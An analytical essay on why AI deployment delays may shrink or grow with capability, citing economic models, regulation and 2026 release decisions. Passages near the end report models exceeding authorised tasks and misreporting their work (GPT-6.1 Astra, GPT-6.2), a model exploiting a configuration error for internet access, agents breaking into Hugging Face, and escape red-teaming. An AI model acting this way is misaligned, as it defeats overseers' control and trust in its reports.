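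Someone also has to accept liability for the system's mistakes. If an insurer's AI system wrongly denies a claim for a burned-down house, the customer will sue the insurer, no matter which AI wrote the compliance documents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that businesses therefore have strong incentives not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and that these incentives will persist however capable AI becomes. Better evidence about a system's errors could still make an insurer or its lawyers comfortable sooner, so I expect faster testing to shorten delays most where they are waiting for that evidence.

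### The rising cost of waiting

Besides reducing the work of deployment, stronger AI can make organisations start sooner, which would bring the actual delay down towards the necessary one, as Davidson suggests. Waiting two years to deploy the weak system, which saves the claims office $10,000 a month, costs $240,000, and the managers may have more urgent projects. If the strong system saves $200,000 a month, the same wait costs $4.8 million, and they will probably make it their top priority.

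A formula in Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy shows how quickly this cost could rise for a whole economy. If AI automates a share x of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output grows by a factor of at least 1 ÷ (1 − x). If AI labour is also unlimited, output grows by up to the cube of that factor, given Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit production.

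| Share of tasks automated | Lowest increase in output | Highest increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

By the lower figures, delaying automation for a year forgoes a quarter of a year's present output when AI can do 20% of tasks, and three years' present output when it can do 75%. The higher figures are unrealistic in the short run because the formula leaves out machinery and buildings. When Davidson includes them, his "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing all cognitive work would raise output only about sixfold until people built more machinery and buildings. The output lost by waiting still rises steeply as AI becomes more capable, but there is a limit to how much can be lost.

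Competition also pushes firms to deploy AI sooner. An insurer that waits while its rivals use AI to halve their costs loses customers as well as savings. Davidson expects competition to limit delays in strategically important fields, and Sarma and colleagues mention geopolitical as well as commercial pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a country gains more from spreading AI through its economy than from inventing it first, which gives governments a reason to hurry. But they don't think a government can spread it overnight, whatever its policies.

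Urgency can remove only the time that organisations spend waiting. If the claims office started work on the strong system immediately, its delay would fall from 13 months to 7. Any further reduction would have to come from less redesign, faster integration or faster testing.

Organisations also have to notice what they lose by not using AI. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. When the people using a system can't tell whether it helps, their managers can hardly work out what they would lose without it. The benefit would be easier to see if a system cleared the whole backlog of claims in a weekend.

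Hurrying can also lengthen delays. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that pressure for quick returns may lead organisations to deploy agents inappropriately, or to abandon them when the benefits come more slowly than promised. An office might abandon a system, for example, and only try again two years later. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) cites the sociologist Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, in which most failures happen after an organisation decides to adopt a technology, while it is putting the technology into practice or deciding whether to keep it. Organisations with more to lose by waiting decide sooner, but that doesn't make them better at implementing the technology.

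### Reusing what earlier systems needed

The first AI system in an organisation needs a supplier, a contract, a security review and access to data, but the next one may need much less. Microsoft, which sells infrastructure for AI agents, says they need an identity, permissions, a connection to the company's data, a record of their actions and links to the tools employees use. If the claims office has set these up for the weak system, its contract and security review for the strong one can take one month instead of two.

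Some of this groundwork is older than modern AI. According to the software company Salesforce, cloud computing took roughly a decade to become widely accepted after 1999, partly because IT departments were reluctant to keep their data on servers they didn't control. AI companies now sell their models through the same cloud services, so they don't have to overcome that reluctance again. A supplier can also replace the model inside a product that customers already use, so a new ability may reach them without their deciding to adopt it.

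Suppliers also learn from earlier installations. *The State of AI* describes engineers who see what blocks a deployment and report it to the product teams, which makes later deployments easier. *The Deployment Wall* cites research suggesting that a worse technology in a well-prepared organisation outperforms a better one in an unprepared organisation. So even weak AI that achieves little could shorten the delay for strong AI, if installing it leaves the organisation better prepared.

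Lava (2026) claims the opposite about integrations built by a supplier's visiting engineers, saying that customers are "back to the start" whenever a new model comes out. Lava benefits from this claim because it sells connections that work with any model, but the problem is plausible. Instructions and tests that engineers wrote around the old model's behavior may have to be redone, even if the link to the claims database still works.

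The weak system's permissions carry over only in part, because it was allowed to read claims and the strong one needs permission to pay them. In *How Do You Diffuse AI Into the Real World?*, Shenoy (2026) recommends giving AI more independence in stages, from assisting a person to doing long tasks alone, instead of starting with an unproven AI co-worker. Under this approach, the weak system's record helps the strong one earn trust, but the office still has to watch the strong one work before giving it full control.

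Reuse will also help some organisations more than others. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies' use of ChatGPT, finds that the earliest adopters among American public companies were larger and relied more on intangible assets, such as software and expertise. These companies will have the most to reuse when stronger systems arrive, so their delays could shrink quickly, while a small insurer with paper files would have to start from the beginning.

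The arguments about reuse and the drop-in worker conflict somewhat. If strong AI needs so little preparation that organisations can skip weaker systems, those that do will have no contracts, connections or experience to reuse. If the claims office had skipped the weak system, and its contract and its connections to records and payments had each taken a month longer as a result, the strong system would have taken 15 months to deploy instead of 13. That is still less than half as long as the weak one took.

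## Why might delays grow as AI becomes more capable?

The claims office deployed its second AI system faster than its first. But if AI is aligned, Davidson weakly expects delays in the wider economy to grow by about seven years on the way to AI that does nearly all cognitive work. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives three reasons. New technologies usually take decades to noticeably affect economic growth, as computers and the internet did. Workers and organisations that expect AI to replace them will try to block it. And people will hesitate to hand over almost all decisions to AI, even with strong evidence that it is safe.

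These are reasons for deployment to be slow, but they would lengthen impact takeoff only if the delay grew as AI became more capable. The usual slowness of adopting new technology doesn't obviously increase with capability. A company that needs five years to reorganise its work around a weak system may need five years for a strong one, or fewer if the strong one can take over a whole role. Resistance should grow, because AI that can do more jobs threatens more people. Caution has the clearest link to capability, since it depends on how much authority people would be giving up. Davidson imagines how people would react to letting AI run the government, a decision that doesn't arise while AI can only summarise documents. He expects some of this caution to be unreasonable, because AI making decisions will feel "creepy and weird" to many people. While people remain this cautious, they will insist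 on approving AI's decisions, and the speed at which they do so will limit how much AI can add to the economy.

### The slowest sectors come last

Even ordinary slowness can make the delay grow, because some organisations adopt AI more slowly than others. The first 20% of tasks can all come from employers that adopt it quickly, but AI can't reach 95%, the point at which Davidson's ten years end, until slower organisations such as courts, hospitals and tax offices use it too.

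Suppose that on a single day in 2030, AI becomes able to do every cognitive task. Suppose also that software and media companies do 20% of the work and take one year to deploy it, while the slowest hospitals and government offices take eight. AI then does 20% of tasks in 2031 and all of them in 2038. Impact takeoff lasts 0 + (8 − 1) = 7 years, even though capabilities takeoff takes no time and no organisation becomes slower.

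In many of the slow sectors, mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind modern language models.

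A major reason, they argue, is safety, because a complex model can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in the tests the tool had part of the answer in advance.

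If AI learns low-stakes work first and high-stakes work later, the delay will grow as AI advances. But AI doesn't strictly follow that order. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of bar exam takers, so AI showed some skill in a high-stakes profession early on. Narayanan and Kapoor think the score is weak evidence of whether it could practise law, because the exam rewards memory, and the tasks that would change the profession most, such as preparing legal filings, are much harder to evaluate.

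### Longer tests for more powerful systems

When AI works with less supervision, organisations can tolerate fewer errors, and rare errors take longer to find. If a system handles *n* cases without a serious error, we can be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

The claims office might accept one bad summary in 100 from its weak system, because an employee will probably notice the mistake. Checking that the system meets this standard takes 300 claims. The office might accept only one wrongful refusal in 10,000 from its strong system, and checking that takes 30,000 claims. At 1,000 claims a month, the test takes nine days for the weak system and two and a half years for the strong one.

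Few offices would wait that long. Some would have an employee approve each refusal, which would get the system into use sooner but leave part of the task to a person. Ten insurers could also pool their trials and finish in three months. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt that organisations will learn from each other so easily. Organisations may not want to share sensitive data with AI companies, privacy law may not let them, and much of what they know is unwritten.

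Longer tasks also take longer to test. A developer can test a question-answering system hundreds of times in a day if each answer takes a minute. But if a system runs three-month projects, the first result takes three months, however many copies the developer tests at once.

A model that could help someone make a weapon or break into a bank needs safeguards that weaker models don't need, such as filters on requests, checks on customers and protection against theft of the model. The developer has to test these safeguards as well as the model. Some developers already restrict who can use their strongest models.

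Self-driving cars show how slow this process can be, although people disagree about why. Like chess programs, the cars improved by practising, but Narayanan and Kapoor say this took more than two decades instead of hours because safety limited how much more driving developers could allow at each stage.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. If AI learned from experience as efficiently as they do, it wouldn't need decades of practice on the roads.

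Even if an AI learned to drive in an afternoon, its developer would still have to show that the car is safe. A teenager can get a licence after a short test partly because people have long experience of how teenagers drive. A new kind of driver has no such record, so its developer may need millions of miles of evidence.

### Wider displacement and wider opposition

Workers' resistance may delay deployment more as AI becomes more capable. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay in 2025, copywriters and translators were among the few occupations that had lost many jobs to AI, and they had little power to stop it. Doctors and lawyers have more power because their professions help decide who may practise, so resistance may become more effective as AI reaches their work. It may also become more common. If AI threatened half of all jobs instead of 5%, its opponents could be numerous enough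 to decide elections.

Sarma and colleagues note that organised opposition, including movements to pause development of the most advanced AI, could slow deployment regardless of what the technology can do. But opponents may lose some power as AI improves. Strikes work because employers need the workers who are striking. Once AI can do the whole job, a strike may only encourage an employer to replace its workers sooner, so workers have to rely on politics.

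Delays might grow because legislation is slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December and signed the final amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The whole process takes about a year and a half, which is half the length of Davidson's three-year capabilities takeoff. A law that voters demand when 20%-AI starts to take jobs might therefore take effect too late to delay 20%-AI, but in time to delay 100%-AI.

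### Too little computing power for every customer

A developer can run only as many copies of a model as its chips allow. If a new model needs more computing power per task than the old one, the developer can serve fewer customers with it, even as more customers want it.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power has grown about 2.2 times a year. Suppose OpenAI released a model that needed ten times as much computing power per task. At that growth rate, it would take 2.9 years before OpenAI could do as many tasks with the new model as it could with the old one. If better software also halved the computing power needed for each task every ten months, the wait would be about 17 months.

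Davidson's definition of "readily automate" requires enough computing power, so a shortage of computing power postpones 100%-AI itself rather than lengthening the deployment delay. If the delay is instead measured from when a single copy of the AI can do the task, it includes the time lost to the shortage. Both methods give the same date for AI's impact, as long as the shortage is counted only once.

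Davidson doesn't expect a severe shortage of chips to run AI in his central case. He thinks AI that could do any cognitive task would take enormous computing power to train, and probably wouldn't exist before about 2035. By then, the world could have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI. If such AI takes much less computing power to train than he expects, it will arrive sooner, when there are fewer chips to run it on, and its developers may have to turn away far more customers.

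Larger amounts of computing capacity take longer to build. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to a project's *lead time*, the time from planning a new model to deploying it.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
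| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Epoch AI estimates that a developer could have a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030 if recent trends continued, but would actually have to wait until about 2035. Most of this wait comes before the developer trains the model, so it isn't a deployment delay. It makes capabilities takeoff longer, which also makes impact takeoff longer even if the deployment delay stays the same.

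The two kinds of waiting affect each other. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, so Epoch AI expects them to fund one step, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. If customers are slow to adopt a model, that decision comes later. Epoch AI also gives reasons why the effect might be smaller than it predicts. Better benchmarks might show investors what a model is worth before anyone deploys it, and determined companies can build data centres faster than usual. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when similar projects typically take one to two years.

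### The speed of human and institutional change

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that deployment depends on how fast people and institutions can change. A company can put a free AI product online for everyone in a day, but people still have to change their habits and learn which uses are risky. Organisations then have to restructure, and legislators sometimes have to change the law. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

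*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that better AI won't remove these limits because they lie outside the AI. Its example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. It also finds that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't holding it up, since earlier technology has already made the easy improvements. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a similar difficulty inside companies, where an AI system that does well in a controlled trial then has to cope with old software, staff turnover, purchasing rules and legal requirements. A large share of promising projects never get into full use.

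Taken literally, this argument implies a constant delay, yet Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change over decades. This is partly because they expect that AI developers themselves will have to wait for feedback from users, and partly because they describe *speed limits*, which make the delay grow.

Suppose organisations can hand over at most 5% of all cognitive tasks to AI each year. They start in 2030, when developers build 20%-AI, and finish handing over the first 20% in 2034. Developers build 100%-AI in 2033, but organisations don't finish handing over the rest until 2050. The delay has grown from four years to 17, so impact takeoff lasts 3 + (17 − 4) = 16 years. If developers had built 100%-AI in 2031 instead, the limit on handovers would still have pushed full use back to 2050, so faster AI progress would only have lengthened the delay to 19 years.

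The main question is whether the 5% would stay fixed. The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on the most careful organisations, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Its example is Grok, a chatbot that began calling itself "MechaHitler" after what the group describes as an untested update. The company briefly took Grok offline, and millions of people went back to asking it questions once it was restored.

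Individuals can also adopt AI without waiting for their employers. A hospital had to buy the sepsis tool, connect it to its records and train its doctors to use it, whereas a doctor can open ChatGPT and ask whether a treatment plan has any problems. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The project thinks AI spreads this way because it is general and somewhat like a person, so a lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal.

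Narayanan and Kapoor read the evidence on doctors differently. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for work such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% is too large to explain by growth between the surveys, so the two studies probably counted different uses or different doctors. Both are also old for a technology that changes this quickly.

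Even the higher figure covers only AI that *advises* doctors. A doctor can ask AI for a second opinion without permission, but the hospital, its insurer and its regulator would all have to agree before AI could prescribe without anyone checking. Informal use could therefore shorten the delay for AI that helps with a task while leaving a long delay for AI that replaces the person doing it. Since 100%-AI adds most of its value by replacing people, this pattern would make the delay grow.

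The AI Futures Project also replies that slow adoption by most organisations may not matter much. In its scenario, the important users are AI companies, governments and militaries. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so AI could become extremely capable while hospitals are still running trials. On this view, takeoff could be long and gradual in the economy but short in military power or AI research. The group accepts, though, that industry will be slower where AI needs robots or rebuilt factories.

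Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, repeatedly improving its own design. Their main argument doesn't depend on ruling this out, because a hospital would still have to agree to use a model that redesigns itself.

### Laws that apply before release or use

Some laws already add work before developers release a model or organisations use it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares similar laws that three US states have passed for developers of the most advanced models. New York's law also requires large developers to register with the state by 1 January 2027.

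| Law | In effect from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and reports on models, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California's, with independent safety audits |

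None of these duties imposes a fixed waiting period. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that a developer in New York must publish its report on a new model before or when it deploys the model. If the developer writes the report while it finishes its own tests, the law may add no delay. The independent audits in Illinois could take longer, especially if auditors are scarce.

The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The stricter duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year, and a company of that size takes in $1 million in less than a day.

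The work needed to meet these duties can grow with capability, even though the list of duties stays the same. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as California's, and every model above it has the same duties. Developers must assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which Mondaq's summary defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The possible causes include expert help with weapons, cyberattacks without human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. Ruling these out takes longer for a model that is good at chemistry and hacking than for one that is bad at both.

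Other laws depend on what an organisation uses AI *for*. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A stronger model doesn't necessarily face stricter rules for the same use. But if organisations adopt stronger AI for more of the regulated uses, the average delay rises even if no rule changes.

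Laws on internal deployment are less settled. California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and New York requires them to submit regular summaries of such assessments. It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026). But the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so a model with that ability can increase its developer's duties.

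### Whether competition wears caution down

A careful company can lose customers to a careless one. If one insurer lets AI refuse claims without a human check and cuts its prices, its rivals will be tempted to drop their checks too. They may do so before anyone has completed the two-and-a-half-year test, and in that case the least cautious insurer will determine how long the delay lasts. The same could happen among AI developers deciding how long to test a new model.

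Competition does less to erode a rule that binds every competitor. New York's law applies to models that developers build, deploy or operate in the state, so a developer can't escape it just by moving its headquarters. An insurer also has less reason to drop its checks if the regulator forbids all insurers from dropping them. Companies can still lobby against such rules, and a government may relax them if it fears falling behind another country.

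Competition also does little to speed up deployment in organisations that have no competitors. People can't switch to another court or tax office that uses better AI. If competition shortens delays only in the sectors that were already quick, it makes impact takeoff longer. Suppose competition cuts the time software and media companies take to deploy AI from three years to one, while the slowest government offices still take eight. AI then does the first 20% of tasks two years sooner but the last tasks no sooner, so impact takeoff lasts two years longer.

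Rivalry between countries could speed up AI adoption in some parts of government. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, earlier than the AI Futures Project had expected in its scenario. Unlike a tax office, a military that fears a foreign rival has a strong reason to take risks with AI.

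## Are developers taking longer to release their strongest models?

If developers become more cautious as their models become more capable, the release delay should grow. This is hard to check because AI companies seldom publish when they finish a model, so outsiders usually know only its release date.

The table includes some routine releases alongside the best-known cases, because a list of only famous delays would make long delays look normal. Outside access includes access by customers and partners, but not by people the developer asks to test a model.

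| Model | Finished, or first used inside the company | First outside access | General access | Stated reason for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | By February 2019 | February 2019, smallest version only | November 2019 | Misuse, such as fake news |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About September 2022 | February 2023, through Microsoft's Bing | March 2023 | Safety research and testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Late in training, date unknown | February 2026 | February 2026 | None known |
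| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | By March 2026 | April 2026 | None at launch, later date unknown | Hacking ability |
| Four Gemini Flash models (Google) | Unknown | By early September 2026 | By early September 2026 | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | By 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | September 2026, exact day unknown | Hacking ability |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | Unknown | Late September 2026 | Late September 2026 | None known |
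| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | By 28 September 2026 | None | None | Exceeding its instructions, inaccurate reports |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Between late July and 30 September 2026 | About 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026, paying users | Testing safeguards |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | Unknown | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026, paying users | None known |

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, because it worried that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the next two in May and August, and the largest in November, almost nine months after the announcement. OpenAI said at that point that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

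OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 six months before the public did, as Pistillo notes. The company reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Some of that work would have been necessary even without any fear of misuse, since it presumably made GPT-4 a better product. Microsoft's Bing was already running on GPT-4 in February 2023, so the first outsiders waited about five months.

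Google moved faster with Gemini 4 Argon. In late July 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was still training Gemini 4 (9to5Google, 2026). Google therefore took at most about ten weeks after finishing the model to reach its first outside users, and at most twelve to reach paying users, less than half as long as GPT-4 took. 9to5Google had expected the model in November or December, based on Google's past releases.

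Google restricted access to Argon for thirteen days as a precaution. It wanted to use early testers' feedback to strengthen the model's safeguards, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, and gave no date for wider access at the time. When access widened on 13 October, people without a paid plan still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

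The release delay for GPT-6 Astra was at least 27 days, but OpenAI could have had the model for months before August. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that on 7 August OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and said in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying users would get it "over the coming days".

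### Routine releases

For most routine releases, the start date of the deployment delay is unknown. Pistillo finds that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 internally before releasing them, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5. Anthropic's staff used several unfinished versions of Opus 4.6 while training continued, so it is unclear when the model counted as finished. If an unfinished version could already do a task, the deployment delay for that task began before the company had a model it could sell.

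Frequent releases are weak evidence of short delays, because a company could release a new model every month and still have held each one for a year before release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna within about a month, a pace that Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, calls "breakneck". Google released its smaller models just as quickly, according to Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. Neither example shows how long the companies held the models before releasing them.

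A long gap between releases is equally weak evidence of long delays. While Google was releasing its Flash models, customers were waiting for a new flagship. Google had planned to launch one called Gemini 3.5 Pro but released Argon instead, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. The wait was a release delay only if Google had a good model and held it back. Google may instead have never got 3.5 Pro to work well enough, in which case customers were waiting for a capability that didn't exist yet.

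### Withholding a model, restricting it and pausing training

News reports often describe several different decisions as a slowdown. Withholding a finished model lengthens the release delay for everything the model can do, while releasing it with its dangerous abilities restricted lengthens the delay only for those abilities. Pausing training delays the capability, so customers get the model later even if the release delay stays the same.

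On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond the tasks that researchers had authorised and didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Both faults are more serious because OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help.

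OpenAI may never release GPT-6.1 Astra. It released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If the newer model can do everything the shelved one could, shelving GPT-6.1 delayed customers' access to those capabilities by 17 to 47 days, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released it.

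It isn't clear that OpenAI had become stricter in general. Both GPT-6.2 models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they ran into when they report on their work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In early tests, they were also worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules. OpenAI released them after adjusting which requests they refuse. Inaccurate reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1, so either that model's faults were much worse or OpenAI's standard is lower than the cancellation suggested.

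Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos Preview falls somewhere between withholding and restricting. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations to find and fix security flaws in important software, but didn't release it to the public. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, had evaluated an early version in March. The selected organisations may therefore have waited only weeks for the model, while other companies couldn't get it at all.

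Pauses in training are separate from delays in release. On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs, tightened network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

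Suppose that, without an 11-day pause, OpenAI would have finished a model on 1 March and released it on 1 May. The pause moves these dates to 12 March and 12 May. Customers get the model 11 days later, but the release delay is still two months.

The pause did lengthen delays in internal deployment. OpenAI also stopped running its most capable models in-house, and employees who had been using a finished model in their work lost access to it for 11 days.

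Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had already paused deployment-focused training of its latest models for two weeks that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This pause is harder to classify. It delayed new abilities if the training would have added them, but it counts toward the release delay if the models could already do the work and the training was meant to make them fit for customers. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

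None of these pauses was long enough to change takeoff speed much. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, about 2% of Davidson's three-year capabilities takeoff.

### One model with two release delays

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to paying users within about a month of warning that it might be dangerous, by treating hacking differently from everything else. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

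OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the full version of Astra's cyber abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). People outside that group could therefore use Astra in September to build a spreadsheet, but not to break into a well-protected system. They couldn't use GPT-6.2 for that either, because it also reached the Critical level and OpenAI tightened its default restrictions on riskier requests. Infobae reports that this made the GPT-6.2 models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, and that OpenAI admits the restrictions get in the way of some legitimate research.

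| Use of Astra-level AI by ordinary customers | Time from 7 August 2026 to access |
|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, coding and other ordinary work | A little over 27 days |
| Advanced hacking | More than 102 days, with no access by 17 November |

A single figure for Astra's release delay would hide this difference. Suppose 95% of the value of a model's work is available after one month, and the other 5%, in cybersecurity, after a year. The average delay is 1.55 months (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 12), so the restriction hardly changes the model's effect on the economy as a whole, but it delays the effect on cybersecurity by eleven months.

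The delay can also depend on who wants to use the model. Google gave cybersecurity defenders early access to Argon through its Fairwind programme, thirteen days before ordinary paying customers. The programme checks each organisation, limits access to approved teams and forbids partners from sharing the model, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Early testing found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world, which Google says earlier models had missed. Making defenders wait for the public launch would have delayed their work without delaying attackers any further.

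### How rivals limit the effect of one developer's restraint

A developer controls when people can use its own model, but not when they can use a rival's. If one company withholds a model for a year, and another reaches the same ability three months later and releases its model after one more month, the world waits four months. In general:

world's wait = the shorter of (developer's own delay) and (time until a rival catches up + rival's release delay)

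If a company withholds a model it would otherwise have released after one month, and a competitor releases a comparable model after four months, the first company's restraint has delayed the world's access by three months. The delay would be the same if the first company withheld its model for five years.

Astra and Argon suggest how short this time can be. Engadget reported that Argon had the same score as GPT-6 Astra on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Paying users could get Argon 40 days after OpenAI began to release Astra, so even if OpenAI had withheld Astra for a year, the public might have had a model with a similar overall score by mid-October. But two models with the same score can't necessarily do the same tasks, and Google might have tested Argon for longer if Astra hadn't been on the market.

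Competition limits the delay much less if all the rivals hold back their models. By autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all restricting access to some of their strongest models. Developers that don't restrict theirs then set the limit, especially those that publish *open-weight* models. Anyone can download the numbers that make up such a model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't withdraw the model later, and users can often remove its safeguards.

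Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. If the same gap applied to hacking, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities in about January 2027. OpenAI's restrictions would then delay the public's access to these abilities by about four months, even if OpenAI kept the restrictions for years.

OpenAI's smaller models show how quickly such abilities can become cheaper. In a company test, GPT-6 Astra ran code of its choice by exploiting known flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine in 31.5% of attempts. Eleven weeks after OpenAI began releasing that model, GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI sells for everyday work, succeeded in 50.5%. Sol costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 53.5%. When a cheap model can do what recently required an expensive one, developers with less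 computing power have a better chance of catching up.

Still, open-weight models may be more than four months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate describes general ability, and open-weight models could be further behind in hacking. Outsiders can also compare only the models they can test. If the best private model is three months ahead of the best public one, an open-weight model that is four months behind the public one is seven months behind the frontier.

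Withholding a model may also slow rivals down, because they can't use it for *distillation*, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues gave this as a reason to keep models private. If open-weight developers rely heavily on distillation, the gap between them and the leading companies would grow once those companies stopped releasing their best models. If open-weight developers mostly make their own discoveries, the gap would stay about the same.

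### Whether delays have grown

Among released models, the known delays have become shorter. GPT-2 took almost nine months, GPT-4 about six, and Argon at most three. But GPT-2's delay is counted from its announcement, because we don't know when OpenAI finished it. We know only an upper limit for Argon's delay and only a lower limit for Astra's. Four models from two companies over seven years are far too few to establish a trend.

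The sample also leaves out unreleased models, which are the most likely to have long delays. Suppose a developer finishes three models in January, releases two of them in March and still hasn't released the third by December. The average delay for the released models is two months, although the third has already waited eleven. The unreleased models that Mills described at Anthropic and OpenAI may come out after a few weeks, or they may have the longest delays of all.

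As in the wider economy, faster progress can widen the gap between private and public models even if the delay stays the same. From 2019 to 2025, the length of software tasks that AI could complete doubled about every seven months, according to research that Pistillo cites. At that rate, a three-month delay means the private model can complete tasks about 1.3 times as long as the public model can (2^(3/7)). If the doubling time fell to four months, the same delay would raise that ratio to about 1.7 (2^(3/4)).

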